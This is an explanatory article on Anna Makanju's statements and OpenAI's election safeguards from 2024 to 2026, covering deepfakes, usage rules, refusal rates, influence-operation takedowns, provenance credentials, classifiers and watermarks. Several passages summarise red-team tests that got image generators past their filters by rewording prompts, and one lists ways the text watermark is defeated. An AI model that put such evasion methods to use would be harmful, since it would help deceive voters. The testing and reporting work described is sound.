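# Anna Makanju on AI and election integrity in 2024

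## Makanju's role and what she said about elections

Anna Makanju was OpenAI's vice president of global affairs in 2024, when more than 40 countries held elections and anyone with an internet connection could generate a convincing image, voice or page of text. OpenAI makes the chatbot ChatGPT and at the time offered an image generator called DALL·E 3. Makanju led the team that dealt with governments, and her job included explaining how the company meant to stop people from using its products to deceive voters. Her recorded statements on elections are few: a passing remark in a podcast, a two-sentence press statement, a few minutes on a panel, some comments at a summit and one letter to a senator. OpenAI also published unsigned text on elections, which should be attributed to the company rather than to her.

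Makanju spent eight years in the Obama administration, according to the Obama Foundation's speaker biography, *Anna Makanju*. Stanford Law School's alumni profile, also titled *Anna Makanju*, lists her jobs there: European and NATO policy at the Pentagon, Russia director at the National Security Council, and special adviser to Vice President Joe Biden on the war in Ukraine and other matters. After working at SpaceX, she joined Facebook in 2018 to establish its policies on election interference and content regulation. Three years later, she moved to OpenAI as head of public policy.

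She has since left the global affairs job and become OpenAI's vice president of global impact. Bret Taylor then announced in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that she would become head of AI for civil society and philanthropy at the nonprofit that controls the company, starting in mid-April 2026. Fortune (2026) covered the announcement that March. In *AI for Civil Society and Philanthropy*, she describes her new programme's first partnership, a $100 million health project that begins with hepatitis C.

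### Why 2024 caused alarm

Concern about AI in the 2024 elections came partly from the number of voters. The Munich Security Conference (2024) estimated more than four billion, while a speaker at Columbia University a few weeks later said two billion, in 80 countries. Most of the worry was about deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered audio, images or video that show a real person saying or doing something they did not. People also feared that AI generators would make it cheaper to run influence operations, which are coordinated, deceptive efforts to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind them. Much of the industry's response relied on provenance, which is information about where a piece of media came from and how it was made or changed.

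One of two cases that came up repeatedly was a fake recording, released in Slovakia shortly before the parliamentary election of September 2023, in which a candidate appeared to be plotting to rig the vote. Dominika Hajdu of GLOBSEC, a think tank founded in Bratislava, described the episode at Columbia, according to a transcript from Aspen Digital (2024). The clip came out on Telegram during the legally required pause in campaigning before the vote, and people then shared it thousands of times on Facebook. Hajdu thought it was a poor fake that a careful listener would have caught. She also counted about 70 pieces of AI-generated content around that election, of which platforms left up roughly half and took down 15.

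The Institute of Global Politics, which co-hosted the event, wrote as if the clip had changed the result. Its *IGP and Aspen Digital Summit Addresses Threat of AI on Global Elections* (2024) describes AI as having been "successfully used to manipulate the vote" and notes that the pro-NATO candidate in the clip lost to a pro-Russia opponent. The candidate's loss after the clip appeared is not evidence that the clip affected the result. According to Hajdu, the nationalist party was already running first, and the progressive party second, when the clip appeared.

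In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire residents answered calls in which a voice imitating President Biden told them not to vote in the state's primary. Richard Blumenthal, chairing a U.S. Senate hearing, stressed how little skill it took to make the fake, which a street magician had made. The Federal Communications Commission pursued a $6 million fine against Steven Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, as Route Fifty reported in *How much did AI really impact the election?* (2024).

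Both fakes were audio. Clint Watts, who runs Microsoft's threat analysis centre, argued at Columbia that audio was the medium to worry about. A voice clone needs less source material than a fake video, and listeners get few contextual clues that it is fake. They can't check whether a politician's walk looks right, and they expect a phone line to sound a bit off.

### January to May 2024

On 16 January 2024, Makanju and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a joint interview at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Bloomberg's recording is titled *OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anna Makanju Talk AI Expansion, US Politics*. In Bloomberg's written report, which TechCentral carried, the remarks on elections are Altman's. He said he did not expect 2024 to be the same as before, and that "our mind is not at ease". Makanju is quoted on regulation, saying she found it remarkable how bipartisan the debate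 on AI had stayed.

She also gave an interview in Davos to a World Economic Forum podcast (2024). Asked what to expect from governments that year, she said attention was "really shifting now to elections". On AI safety in general, she said she didn't think anyone should trust companies to self-regulate, though she thought regulators needed the companies' knowledge.

On 16 February, at the Munich Security Conference, OpenAI and other technology firms signed the Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections, a set of voluntary commitments. In a statement for the launch, Makanju committed OpenAI to enforcing policies against abuse and making AI-generated content more transparent, and said the company looked forward to working with industry, civil society and governments. Her statement was generic and interchangeable with most of the other signatories' statements.

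She spoke at most length at Columbia on 28 March. Hillary Clinton chaired her panel, and the other members, according to Aspen Digital's programme, were Michigan's secretary of state Jocelyn Benson, the former homeland security secretary Michael Chertoff, and Dara Lindenbaum of the Federal Election Commission. The two transcripts are machine-made and differ in small ways, so the video is a better source for her exact wording.

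Clinton asked whether the panel was overstating the danger. Makanju did not answer directly, but said the good news was that companies, officials and the press were not coming into this election unprepared. She contrasted this with 2016, when she was handling Russia at the White House. She said OpenAI had been thinking about elections since GPT-2, an early text model that the company declined to open-source partly because it feared people would use it to interfere with democratic processes. OpenAI withheld the full model in February 2019 but released it that November, which she did not mention. She then listed the current defences: a ban on DALL·E images of real people, especially politicians; signed metadata that identifies an image as AI-made; work with the National Association of Secretaries of State; and investigators who had recently blocked several state-backed users.

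Makanju made her boldest statement in reply to Chertoff, who had described an information warrior sending millions of messages, each tailored to one voter and invisible to everyone else. She said this was not currently possible with OpenAI's tools because nobody could connect them to a chatbot and aim it at voters. In her letter two months later, she made a weaker comparable claim, that OpenAI does "not allow" developers to build chatbots that pretend to be candidates or institutions. This claim is easier to defend because it describes a prohibition rather than an impossibility.

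At a Semafor summit on 18 April, Makanju talked about broadband access and elections. She called the acceleration of deepfakes a major concern and warned of the "liar's dividends". She said the task was to make people aware of deepfakes without "overstating the case of nothing is real anymore".

The last item is the letter of 29 May to Senator Mark Warner, who had written to OpenAI about the Munich accord. Makanju (2024) describes the company's work on provenance, voting information and public education. She signed the letter, which uses "I" in its first sentence and "we" after that, and it reads as if several people wrote it.

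### Her position as an argument

Makanju never set out her full argument in one place, but her statements form a coherent one. Its first point is that developers must stop abuse of their own tools. At Columbia, she distinguished companies that generate content, such as OpenAI, from those that distribute it, such as social networks. OpenAI can refuse to make a fake of a candidate, but it cannot remove one from Facebook.

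One company's products account for only a small part of the problem. Hajdu raised this objection at the same event, asking what happens when a fake appears 24 hours before the vote and the tool behind it belongs to a company in Russia or China that never agreed to mark anything. OpenAI's rules don't apply to that company's tools. They still matter because they take away a cheap and good tool, but a determined operator can use another one.

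That is one reason she emphasised provenance so heavily. If voters could see the origin and history of a picture or clip, they could judge it for themselves, whoever made it. But at Columbia she called signed metadata an incomplete solution, and in the letter she writes that every provenance technique has "strengths and limitations" and that the effectiveness of some depends on other companies adopting them. Two examples support her caution. The New Hampshire voters heard a voice over the phone and had no file to inspect. Watts reported that the most effective recent trick of Russian operators was to paste a real news organisation's logo onto a picture, which takes no AI.

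She concluded from these limits that companies, governments and civil society have to act together. "No single actor is going to be able to be fully effective," she told Clinton. Few people at Columbia disagreed, but several named obstacles. Chertoff pointed to lawsuits in which US states were trying to stop the federal government from sharing information about disinformation with platforms. Hajdu worried about Telegram, where the Slovak clip first appeared and which did not take part in the exchanges among the large American firms. In May, Altman described another obstacle in Brookings' *Shifting Geopolitics in the Age of AI* (2024). He said competitors who coordinate risk breaking antitrust law, so they need lawyers present and can't simply call each other.

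### The liar's dividend

Makanju also held that warnings about fakes must not teach people to distrust everything. This is the part of her position that researchers have tested directly.

The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron introduced the term "liar's dividend" in *Deep Fakes* (2019), an article in the California Law Review. It is the benefit a dishonest person gets when public awareness of fakes makes genuine evidence easier to dismiss. For example, a politician caught on a real recording can say that a computer made it. He doesn't have to prove this if his supporters find it possible. Chesney and Citron noted that the dividend grows as the public learns more about deepfakes. A successful awareness campaign therefore makes the excuse more believable.

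Semafor's reporter described Makanju's warning a little differently, as being about a public so distrustful of all content that it no longer knows what to believe. The two ideas are related, but voters might believe one politician's false excuse and still trust the news in general.

Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the excuse in *The Liar's Dividend* (American Political Science Review, 2024). They ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants saw reports of real scandals involving real politicians, but the researchers made up the politicians' responses and varied them. Some responses played on uncertainty by claiming that nobody can tell what is true these days. Others rallied supporters against the opponents who were supposedly spreading the story. The researchers then measured support for the politician.

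Falsely calling the evidence fake raised support for the politician across party lines when the evidence was a written report. Both kinds of response helped the politician more than apologising or staying silent. They were largely ineffective against video evidence, and the false claims did not lower people's general trust in the media.

The liar's dividend is real, but in these experiments it came mostly from denying written stories, an old tactic that needs no deepfakes. There was little support for the version Makanju had most reason to fear, in which a politician dismisses genuine footage. I would treat that result cautiously, because the surveys predate widely available video generators, and people who have since seen good synthetic video may be readier to doubt a real one. The finding on media trust also counts somewhat against the broader worry in Semafor's interpretation, although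 a single false claim in a survey is much less exposure than a year of headlines. The experiments varied what the politician said but not how much participants had heard about deepfakes, so they leave open whether public warnings make the excuse work better, and her advice depends on the answer.

Others shared her concern. Ginny Badanes of Microsoft, in GZERO Media's *AI & election security* (2024), welcomed growing awareness of AI fakes but said people were starting to question whether they could trust what they saw. *Don't Panic Yet*, a report from the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the related argument that alarmist talk about AI and elections could itself reduce trust in democracy. Even the Munich signatories differed on what to tell the public. Dana Rao of Adobe wanted campaigns to teach people that "they can't trust everything they see and hear online", which is close to the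 message Makanju thought companies should handle with care. Her own letter calls public education about deepfakes "vital". The positions are compatible if people also learn how to confirm that real footage is real. Provenance could help with this, since cameras and news organisations can sign genuine material too. But as long as most genuine footage is unsigned, a liar can cite the missing signature as evidence that real footage is fake.

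### Altman's different worry

At the Brookings event on 7 May, Altman instead emphasised the risk of sophisticated one-to-one persuasion, which he thought only AI might make possible, and he wanted more of the monitoring to focus on it. He said that the predicted flood of misinformation had not arrived, though it still might. He was fairly relaxed about "more of the same" because he thought society had built up both technical defences and "societal antibodies" against it.

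Almost everything Makanju promoted that spring deals with faked media. Labeling images doesn't help someone whom a chatbot is patiently persuading without forged pictures and perhaps without false statements. What she and Altman addressed differs less than it seems, because she did respond to Chertoff's scenario of individually tailored messages, which is close to what Altman described. But she told Chertoff in March that OpenAI's tools could not do this, and six weeks later Altman named personal persuasion as the thing to watch for and said OpenAI was looking for signals of it.

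## OpenAI's election rules and their enforcement

OpenAI already had a rule aimed at the danger Altman described. The company barred developers from using its models to build applications for political campaigning or lobbying, saying it did not yet know how effective its tools were at personalised persuasion. The ban is part of *How OpenAI is approaching 2024 worldwide elections* (OpenAI, 2024), an unsigned policy that OpenAI published on 15 January 2024 and updated three times that year. The policy also covers images of real people, questions about how to vote, and influence operations.

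### Bans on developers

Developers build on OpenAI's models through its API, which connects outside software to a model, or by making a GPT, a customised version of ChatGPT. OpenAI banned campaigning and lobbying tools, as well as chatbots that pose as real people or institutions, such as a candidate or a local government. It also banned applications that discourage voting, whether by misstating who is eligible or claiming that a vote is meaningless.

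These rules are terms of use, and they do not stop a developer from building a forbidden chatbot. Enforcement starts only after someone notices a violation. Users can report a GPT, and OpenAI's staff can then investigate and close the account.

The first public case came within days and involved Dean.Bot, which a company called Delphi had built with OpenAI's models. The bot answered voters' questions in the voice of Dean Phillips, a congressman challenging Biden for the Democratic nomination, and told users that it was an AI. A super PAC supporting Phillips had commissioned it. OpenAI suspended Delphi's account that same week and cited its rules against campaigning and against impersonating people without their consent, the Washington Post reported. Delphi then took the bot down.

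OpenAI acted quickly, but this was an easy case because the bot was public, carried a candidate's name and had drawn questions from a national newspaper. If a campaign used the API to write thousands of private messages, each tailored to one voter, outsiders would find it much harder to notice. The episode is also hard to reconcile with Makanju's assurance to Chertoff two months later, since someone had already aimed a chatbot built on OpenAI's models at voters, and OpenAI had stopped them only afterwards. The company's November 2024 figures don't include the number of suspended developers, so there is no way to tell how many similar cases it found.

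### Images of real people

DALL·E 3 was supposed to refuse requests for pictures of real people, including candidates. OpenAI estimated that ChatGPT rejected more than 250,000 requests for images of Trump, Harris, Vance, Biden and Walz in the month before the US election.

That number shows that the filter was working and that many people ran into it. OpenAI did not publish how many such requests succeeded, so we can't calculate a failure rate. The number also doesn't separate attempts at propaganda from harmless requests, such as a birthday card with Trump on it, or show how many people went to another generator after being refused.

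The figure may be too low even as a count of interventions. For *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms' Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*, Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025) turned 200 news headlines about eight politicians into 400 image prompts and sent them all to three generators every week from August to November 2024. OpenAI blocked 1,227 of 7,200 requests, or 17%. But its system also rewrote prompts before passing them to DALL·E 3, and only 1% of the rewritten prompts still contained a politician's name. A request for Tim Walz on the campaign trail became a request for "a Caucasian male politician". Nearly 6,000 requests got through, almost all with the name removed. The researchers analysed the wording of the prompts rather than the faces in the pictures, but judged that the rewriting effectively limited the model's usefulness for political deepfakes.

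OpenAI blocked prompts inconsistently. Greene and colleagues wrote two versions of each prompt with the same meaning, and when OpenAI blocked one, it blocked the other only a quarter of the time. StarryAI, another of the three services, blocked none of the prompts.

The rule had a bigger gap in what it covered. In March 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a campaign group, tried 40 prompts on each of four image generators. Half asked for Biden or Trump in compromising situations and half for scenes suggesting election fraud or voter intimidation. Researchers tried each prompt as written, then reworded it to try to get around the safeguards. They counted a result as a failure if at least two of three reviewers found it both realistic and misleading.

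ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, did best of the four, failing on 28% of the prompts, compared with 65% for Midjourney. The original wording produced no realistic images, so every failure came from a reworded prompt. ChatGPT Plus also blocked every candidate image, so all its failures were on the voting prompts, where it failed 55% of the time. A filter that looks for real people would not block a picture of ballots in a dumpster, which could support a false claim of fraud just as well as a fake image of a candidate. The group chose its prompts to probe for weaknesses, so the 55% is weak evidence of how the tool performs in ordinary use.

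NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, got a similar ranking from a smaller test. It gave three image generators 20 prompts based on false news stories. DALL·E made 2 of the images, Midjourney made 9, and Grok, the chatbot on X, made 16.

### Questions about voting

When an American asked ChatGPT certain procedural questions, such as where to vote, it was supposed to point them to CanIVote.org, a site run by the National Association of Secretaries of State. In May 2024, OpenAI added a similar referral, to the European Parliament's election site. Starting on election day in November, ChatGPT told people who asked about US results to check news sources such as the Associated Press and Reuters, or their state or local election board.

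OpenAI counted roughly 1 million responses that referred people to CanIVote.org in the month before the election, and about 2 million that included the results message on election day and the day after. It did not say how many voting questions got no referral, how many people followed the link, or whether the rest of each answer was right.

Angwin, Nelson and Palta (2024), in *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, tested how accurately AI models answer election questions. On 25 January 2024, ten days after OpenAI published its policy, their AI Democracy Projects brought together more than 40 election officials and AI experts, who put 26 questions to five models and rated the 130 answers. A majority of raters judged about half of the answers inaccurate. OpenAI's GPT-4 did much better than the other models, but one in five of its 26 answers was still wrong.

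Some of those errors could have kept someone from voting. GPT-4 said Texans could wear a MAGA hat to the polls, which state law forbids. It left out same-day registration in Nevada and wrongly implied that people there with felony convictions had to have their rights restored before they could register. None of its answers mentioned CanIVote.org.

One objection to the findings is that the testers used the API rather than ChatGPT. Meta called its own results "meaningless" for that reason, and Google said its API might behave differently from its chatbot. OpenAI didn't make this argument in its published reply. Its spokesperson, Kayla Wood, said only that the company would keep working to "elevate accurate voting information, enforce our policies, and improve transparency".

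The objection has some force, because OpenAI had promised the referral for ChatGPT, not for every product built on its models. GPT-4 also did well without the referral on the question it was designed for. When asked where to vote in a given zip code, GPT-4 declined to list polling places and gave correct links to official sources. But the referral did not help voters who used these models inside other companies' apps, through the API. Angwin and colleagues pointed out that voters often encounter the models this way and may not know it.

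*Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) describes a survey of 12 models, with over 12,000 questions asked almost daily from July to November 2024, but still calls the practical effect of companies' election safeguards unclear.

### Influence operations

OpenAI's investigators look for groups of accounts that produce material for covert campaigns. They ban the accounts, share what they find with other companies and publish some of the cases. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (May 2024) listed five operations the company had stopped in three months. The company said none appeared to have gained a meaningfully larger audience through its services.

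In August 2024, OpenAI banned a group of Iranian ChatGPT accounts that had been used to write long articles and short social media comments, in English and Spanish, about the US presidential campaign and other subjects. According to Axios' *OpenAI deactivates ChatGPT accounts linked to Iranian disinformation operation* (2024), this was the first operation focused on the US election that OpenAI had found and removed. Microsoft had already reported some of the websites involved and named the group behind them Storm-2035. According to OpenAI's *Operation "STORM-2035"* (2024), its investigators traced the articles to five websites and the comments to more than a dozen fake personas on X and one on Instagram. After OpenAI shared what it knew, Meta confirmed that the Instagram account had an Iranian connection.

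OpenAI's *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* (2024) reported no sign that the material reached a meaningful audience. After the election, the company said it had seen no US election operation go viral or build a lasting audience with its models. These findings are the best evidence for the enforcement programme because they concern what happened to the content, not only how many accounts OpenAI closed. But they cover only the operations OpenAI caught, and the company has an interest in finding that they had little impact. An operation that ran an open-weight model on its own computers would not appear in OpenAI's logs.

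Banned operations can also return. OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025) reports that what was probably the same operation came back. It prompted ChatGPT in Persian for batches of short comments, which accounts on X posted while posing as residents of the countries they discussed. OpenAI banned it again.

A more worrying case followed in October 2026. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes how OpenAI detected and stopped an Iranian effort to place almost 100 fabricated stories by seven invented reporters in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Legitimate outlets published some of them. Storm-2035 had posted its articles on its own websites, where few people saw them, but these operators could reach the existing readers of real publications.

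### Persuasion and the campaign ban

OpenAI had presented the campaign ban as temporary, to last "until we know more" about persuasion. Its safety framework also listed persuasion among the dangerous capabilities the company measured in new models before release. In April 2025 OpenAI took persuasion off that list and said it would deal with the risk through its usage policies, including the restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and through investigations of misuse.

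Researchers published much stronger evidence on the question that December. Before the 2024 election, Lin and colleagues had about 2,300 Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for either Harris or Trump. They reported in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, published in Nature, that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland shifted opposition voters by around 10 points. In Science the same month, Hackenburg and colleagues reported tests of 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. They found that the methods that made models most persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

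These participants had agreed to talk politics with a chatbot, and much of a campaign's difficulty is getting real voters to do that, so the effects outside an experiment are probably smaller. The results still support the worry Altman voiced in May 2024 better than any evidence available then, and they make it harder to justify dropping persuasion from the list of measured risks. A ban on campaign tools works only where OpenAI can see who is using its models and why. Measuring persuasiveness before release would at least show how much depends on the ban.

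OpenAI has kept the ban but narrowed it. *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) prohibits using the company's products to create or distribute "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Campaigns may use them for internal briefings, planning, translation, everyday writing and administration. ChatGPT now carries advertising, but OpenAI does not accept political ads. The company also gives a new reason for the restriction, saying that the public, policymakers, campaigns and companies are still working out norms for AI in politics.

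The line between everyday writing and mass messaging will be hard to enforce, since a campaign can draft a text message once and send it a million times. Campaigns are also already using chatbots before norms for their use are settled. Bayar (2026), in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*, warns that as campaigns use chatbots more, voters may receive false information or promises that the campaign does not endorse.

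### Voting information in 2026

OpenAI now provides election information inside ChatGPT instead of only referring users elsewhere. Democracy Works, a nonprofit that compiles voting rules with state and local officials, supplies registration deadlines and polling locations, with links to official sources. The Associated Press supplies live vote counts for the United States and Brazil once polls close.

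This should help with the kind of mistake GPT-4 made about Nevada, but tests during the 2026 campaign still found many problems. The States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Google's AI products on common voter questions. Both had improved but connected voters with authoritative information less than half the time. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports on 151,872 answers from seven AI products across 63 contested races. Accuracy varied a lot by product, and there were significant gaps between English and Spanish answers. Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, covers a review of 3,000 AI-generated voter guides, which found that chatbots got basic information wrong at rates as high as 48%. The last two cover several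 companies' products, so their headline figures aren't ChatGPT's error rate. OpenAI's Democracy Works integration was also new that autumn, and much of this testing may have missed it.

### Election images in 2026

In March 2025 OpenAI launched a new image generator in ChatGPT and dropped its general refusal to depict public figures, allowing images of adults unless they opted out. Columbia Journalism Review's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* describes a later test in which the Tow Center at Columbia asked six image and video generators to show 15 well-known people at a protest. ChatGPT agreed for about half of them, including Vance, Harris and all the candidates for mayor of New York, although the 2024 rule would have required it to refuse all 15.

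The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested the new generation of AI tools between February and August 2026, starting with text. When its researchers posed as people sympathetic to election conspiracy theories, all six chatbots rejected every false claim, even under repeated questioning. Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the study, told Hendrix that this result surprised him (*How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, 2026). But half of the answers contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation.

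The results for images were much worse. Every tool the researchers tried produced some convincing fakes, among them a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box and a government memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. ChatGPT's safeguards also varied by version. The slower version would make a fake Homeland Security memo only with a label marking it as fictional and refused to remove the label, while the faster version removed it on request.

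The researchers ran the image tests again in October. By then OpenAI had begun responding with cartoon-style illustrations to requests for scenes of election interference or scenes that might discourage voting. Josh Lawson, its head of elections, said the aim was to "degrade the evidentiary value of an image" while leaving room for satire. Ahmed reports that ChatGPT now consistently answered the fraud prompts with cartoons, and that the gap between the fast and slow versions had closed. Of the companies retested in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, Ahmed and Doyle (2026) found real safety improvements only at OpenAI. Convincing fakes had become easier to produce with Gemini and Meta AI.

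Reporters who tested the safeguard got mixed results. CNET's reporter could get only a cartoon from ChatGPT. But in *ChatGPT's Election-Related Anti-Deepfake Measures Are Intriguing, but Incomplete*, Pearl (2026) got a plausible, realistic image on the first attempt, while Gemini refused the same request. A handful of prompts can't overturn the Brennan Center's result, and Greene and colleagues found in 2024 that OpenAI's filter could block a prompt one week and allow it the next. Still, Pearl's image shows that the safeguard sometimes fails with little effort from the user.

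NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d'images d'OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reports that in an October test, OpenAI's latest image generator produced images carrying false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases. This is compatible with the Brennan Center's praise, because the cartoon rule covers election interference and discouraging people from voting, not fakes that merely embarrass a candidate. In March 2024, ChatGPT blocked every fake of a candidate but failed on more than half of the voting scenes. By October 2026, it handled the voting scenes far better but no longer had a general rule against making pictures of the candidates.

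## Labelling and detecting AI-made media

Without a general ban on pictures of candidates, it matters more whether viewers can find out where a picture came from. In her letter to Warner, Makanju described three ways OpenAI can help them: attaching a signed record to a file, training a model to recognise images from its own generator, and hiding a signal in the picture or sound itself.

### Signed records

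C2PA credentials are signed metadata attached to a file under a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group. OpenAI began adding them to DALL·E 3 images in early 2024. OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) illustrates them with a picture of a caterpillar on a leaf.

When a user asks for a picture, OpenAI's software records which tool made it and what happened to it afterwards, such as a change of file format. The software also calculates a fingerprint of the image, a short code that changes if the image does, and signs the record with a key that only OpenAI holds. In one example, a user generates a picture of a caterpillar and then asks for a Santa hat on it, and the software adds that edit to the record.

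Anyone with the original file can check it on a public website, Content Credentials Verify. OpenAI's help page recommended the site in February 2024, according to a forum's copy of the page, *OpenAI adds C2PA metadata and signature to DALL-E 3 AI-generated images*. The site checks OpenAI's signature and compares the fingerprint with the image. If both match, OpenAI issued the record and nobody has altered the file since. A match doesn't prove that the caption is true or identify who asked for the picture.

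A viewer who finds no credentials on an image learns almost nothing about whether AI made it, because most genuine photographs have none, some AI tools don't add them, and DALL·E 3 images lose them easily. A screenshot copies the visible picture without its credentials, and resizing an image or converting it to another format can break them. OpenAI explained in a case study for the nonprofit Partnership on AI (2024) that someone who wants to deceive people can download an image, erase the metadata and upload it again. On a help page quoted by VentureBeat, OpenAI called metadata "not a silver bullet" and warned that most social media platforms removed it from uploaded images.

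### What social platforms do with the records

Makanju expected that as more companies adopted the standard, users "may even come to expect this kind of metadata". For that to happen, platforms have to keep the metadata or at least show a label based on it. A platform can show a label without keeping the metadata, since it can read the metadata on upload, add its own label and then delete the metadata.

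The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes a test using one clip from Sora, OpenAI's video generator. All eight platforms deleted the clip's credentials. Only YouTube gave viewers any notice, in a description they had to click to open. The notice read "Altered or synthetic content" and did not mention AI.

Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran a larger audit that October. It published 516 posts containing AI-made images and videos on five platforms. The platforms correctly labelled 169, about a third. Google and Meta often failed to label material from their own generators. In March 2026, Indicator repeated the audit with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of the test posts, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram only 15 of 105 images.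 Every platform except Instagram had improved.

OpenAI's files did much better than those averages. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled every OpenAI item in the March audit, according to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry. Many of the other failures came from mismatched formats. Meta's generator put its AI notice in an ordinary photo-metadata field, which Instagram read but LinkedIn did not. Instagram did not seem to read C2PA credentials at all. Pinterest read OpenAI's credentials but not Google's, because Google used a more complex version of the same standard.

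The March results support Makanju's claim that the value of credentials depends on adoption. They also show that coalition membership is a poor measure of adoption. Meta is on the coalition's steering committee, yet Indicator found no sign that Meta's generator was adding the credentials.

AI Forensics, a research nonprofit, examined the posts people find when they search, rather than test posts like those used in these audits. In June 2025, about half of the posts with AI-made imagery among TikTok's top search results had a label. On Instagram, 23% did, but the sample was only 13 posts. Partial labelling may also do some harm. Maurice Jakesch, a computational social scientist cited by IPTC, warned that inconsistent labels could affect online trust in unexpected ways. One plausible effect is that people used to seeing labels will mistake an unlabelled fake for a real picture.

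### Recognising an image without its record

Because people can easily remove metadata, OpenAI also built a detection classifier, a model that estimated the likelihood that DALL·E 3 had made an image. It needed only the picture, so it could still work on a screenshot of the image.

OpenAI published internal results for its DALL·E 3 image classifier on 7 May 2024. The classifier identified about 98% of DALL·E 3 images and wrongly flagged fewer than about 0.5% of images not made by AI. It also flagged 5–10% of images from other companies' generators as DALL·E 3's. Cropping, compression and changes in saturation made little difference, but Government Technology reported that changing the hue cut detection to 82%.

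How far to trust a flag depends on both these error rates and how common DALL·E 3 images are. Suppose a newsroom checks 10,000 images, of which DALL·E 3 made 100 and the rest are photographs. The classifier flags 98 of the DALL·E 3 images and, at a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, about 50 of the photographs, so about one flag in three is wrong. If DALL·E 3 had made half of the 10,000 images, the classifier would correctly flag 4,900 of those and wrongly flag 25 photographs, so about one flag in 200 would be wrong.

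The error rate rises again when other generators' images are in the mix. In this example, they replace 1,000 of the photographs:

| Source | Images | Flagged as DALL·E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 100 | 98 |
| Other AI generators | 1,000 | 50–100 |
| Cameras | 8,900 | about 45 |

Now between half and 60% of the flags fall on images that DALL·E 3 did not make. For an editor who only wants to know whether an image is AI-made, the flags on other generators' images would happen to be correct, and only about a fifth of all flags, those on real photographs, would be wrong. But the classifier would miss at least 900 of the 1,000 images from other generators, so it would be a poor general test for AI-made images.

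Makanju's letter gives none of the figures, but it does disclose the classifier's weakness with other generators. OpenAI was also cautious about who could use the classifier. In January 2024 it said the first testers would include platforms, but in May it invited applications from research labs and journalism nonprofits instead. Sandhini Agarwal, who led OpenAI's work on trustworthy AI, said in Platformer's *Inside OpenAI’s new plan for fighting deepfakes* that the company needed to understand the tool better before it was "let loose in the wild". There was good reason for caution, since a platform that ran the classifier on 100 million ordinary photographs could wrongly flag up to 500,000 of them.

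### Signals hidden in sound and pictures

A watermark is a signal hidden in the media itself that a matching tool can detect. By May 2024, OpenAI had added one to the output of Voice Engine, a model that produced custom voices. The software changes the sound in ways a listener doesn't notice. If someone plays a clip through a loudspeaker and records it, the new file won't have the original's metadata, which is stored alongside the sound, but the watermark may survive because it is part of the sound. However, a watermark carries much less information than a C2PA record, which can list the tool used and each edit.

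An investigator with a recording of a call like those in New Hampshire could in principle test it for a watermark, but would find one only if the caller had used a generator that added it and the watermark had survived the phone line. Few people could have used Voice Engine to make a fake, because it was in a limited research preview.

Makanju called the technique "tamper-resistant". Two months earlier, OpenAI had said in its Partnership on AI case study that motivated adversaries could evade watermarks fairly easily. The two descriptions are compatible if "resistant" means that the signal survives ordinary handling, but a voter might think it also means that the signal survives deliberate attempts to remove it.

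In May 2026, OpenAI began adding SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google DeepMind, to images from ChatGPT and its API (OpenAI, *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, 2026). It extended this to audio in July. Images now carry both SynthID and C2PA credentials, so a screenshot that loses the credentials may still contain the watermark, although heavy cropping or compression can remove it.

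### Why OpenAI held back its text watermark

OpenAI had also developed a watermark for text by 2024 but did not release it. In an August 2024 update, the company said it had put pictures and sound first because people widely considered them riskier. The text watermark was accurate and survived some paraphrasing, but users could defeat it by translating the text, having another model reword it, or asking ChatGPT to insert a special character between all the words and then deleting those characters. OpenAI also worried that the watermark could stigmatise people who use AI to help them write in a second language. Even a low false-positive rate would produce many false accusations across a large volume of text.

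OpenAI also had a commercial reason not to add watermarks, which the update didn't mention. Willison (2024) quotes a Wall Street Journal report on the company's internal surveys from April 2023. People worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one, but nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use ChatGPT less if it added watermarks and a rival did not. Willison argues that with several good models available, watermarking would put a company at a disadvantage without stopping determined cheats.

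European law then changed the company's position. Since 2 August 2026, regulators have enforced the EU AI Act's requirement to mark AI output in a machine-detectable form, according to InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation* (2026). In October, OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) announced a text watermark for ChatGPT users in the EU, but still described the technology as early and significantly limited. The watermark is off by default for developers elsewhere, who can turn it on.

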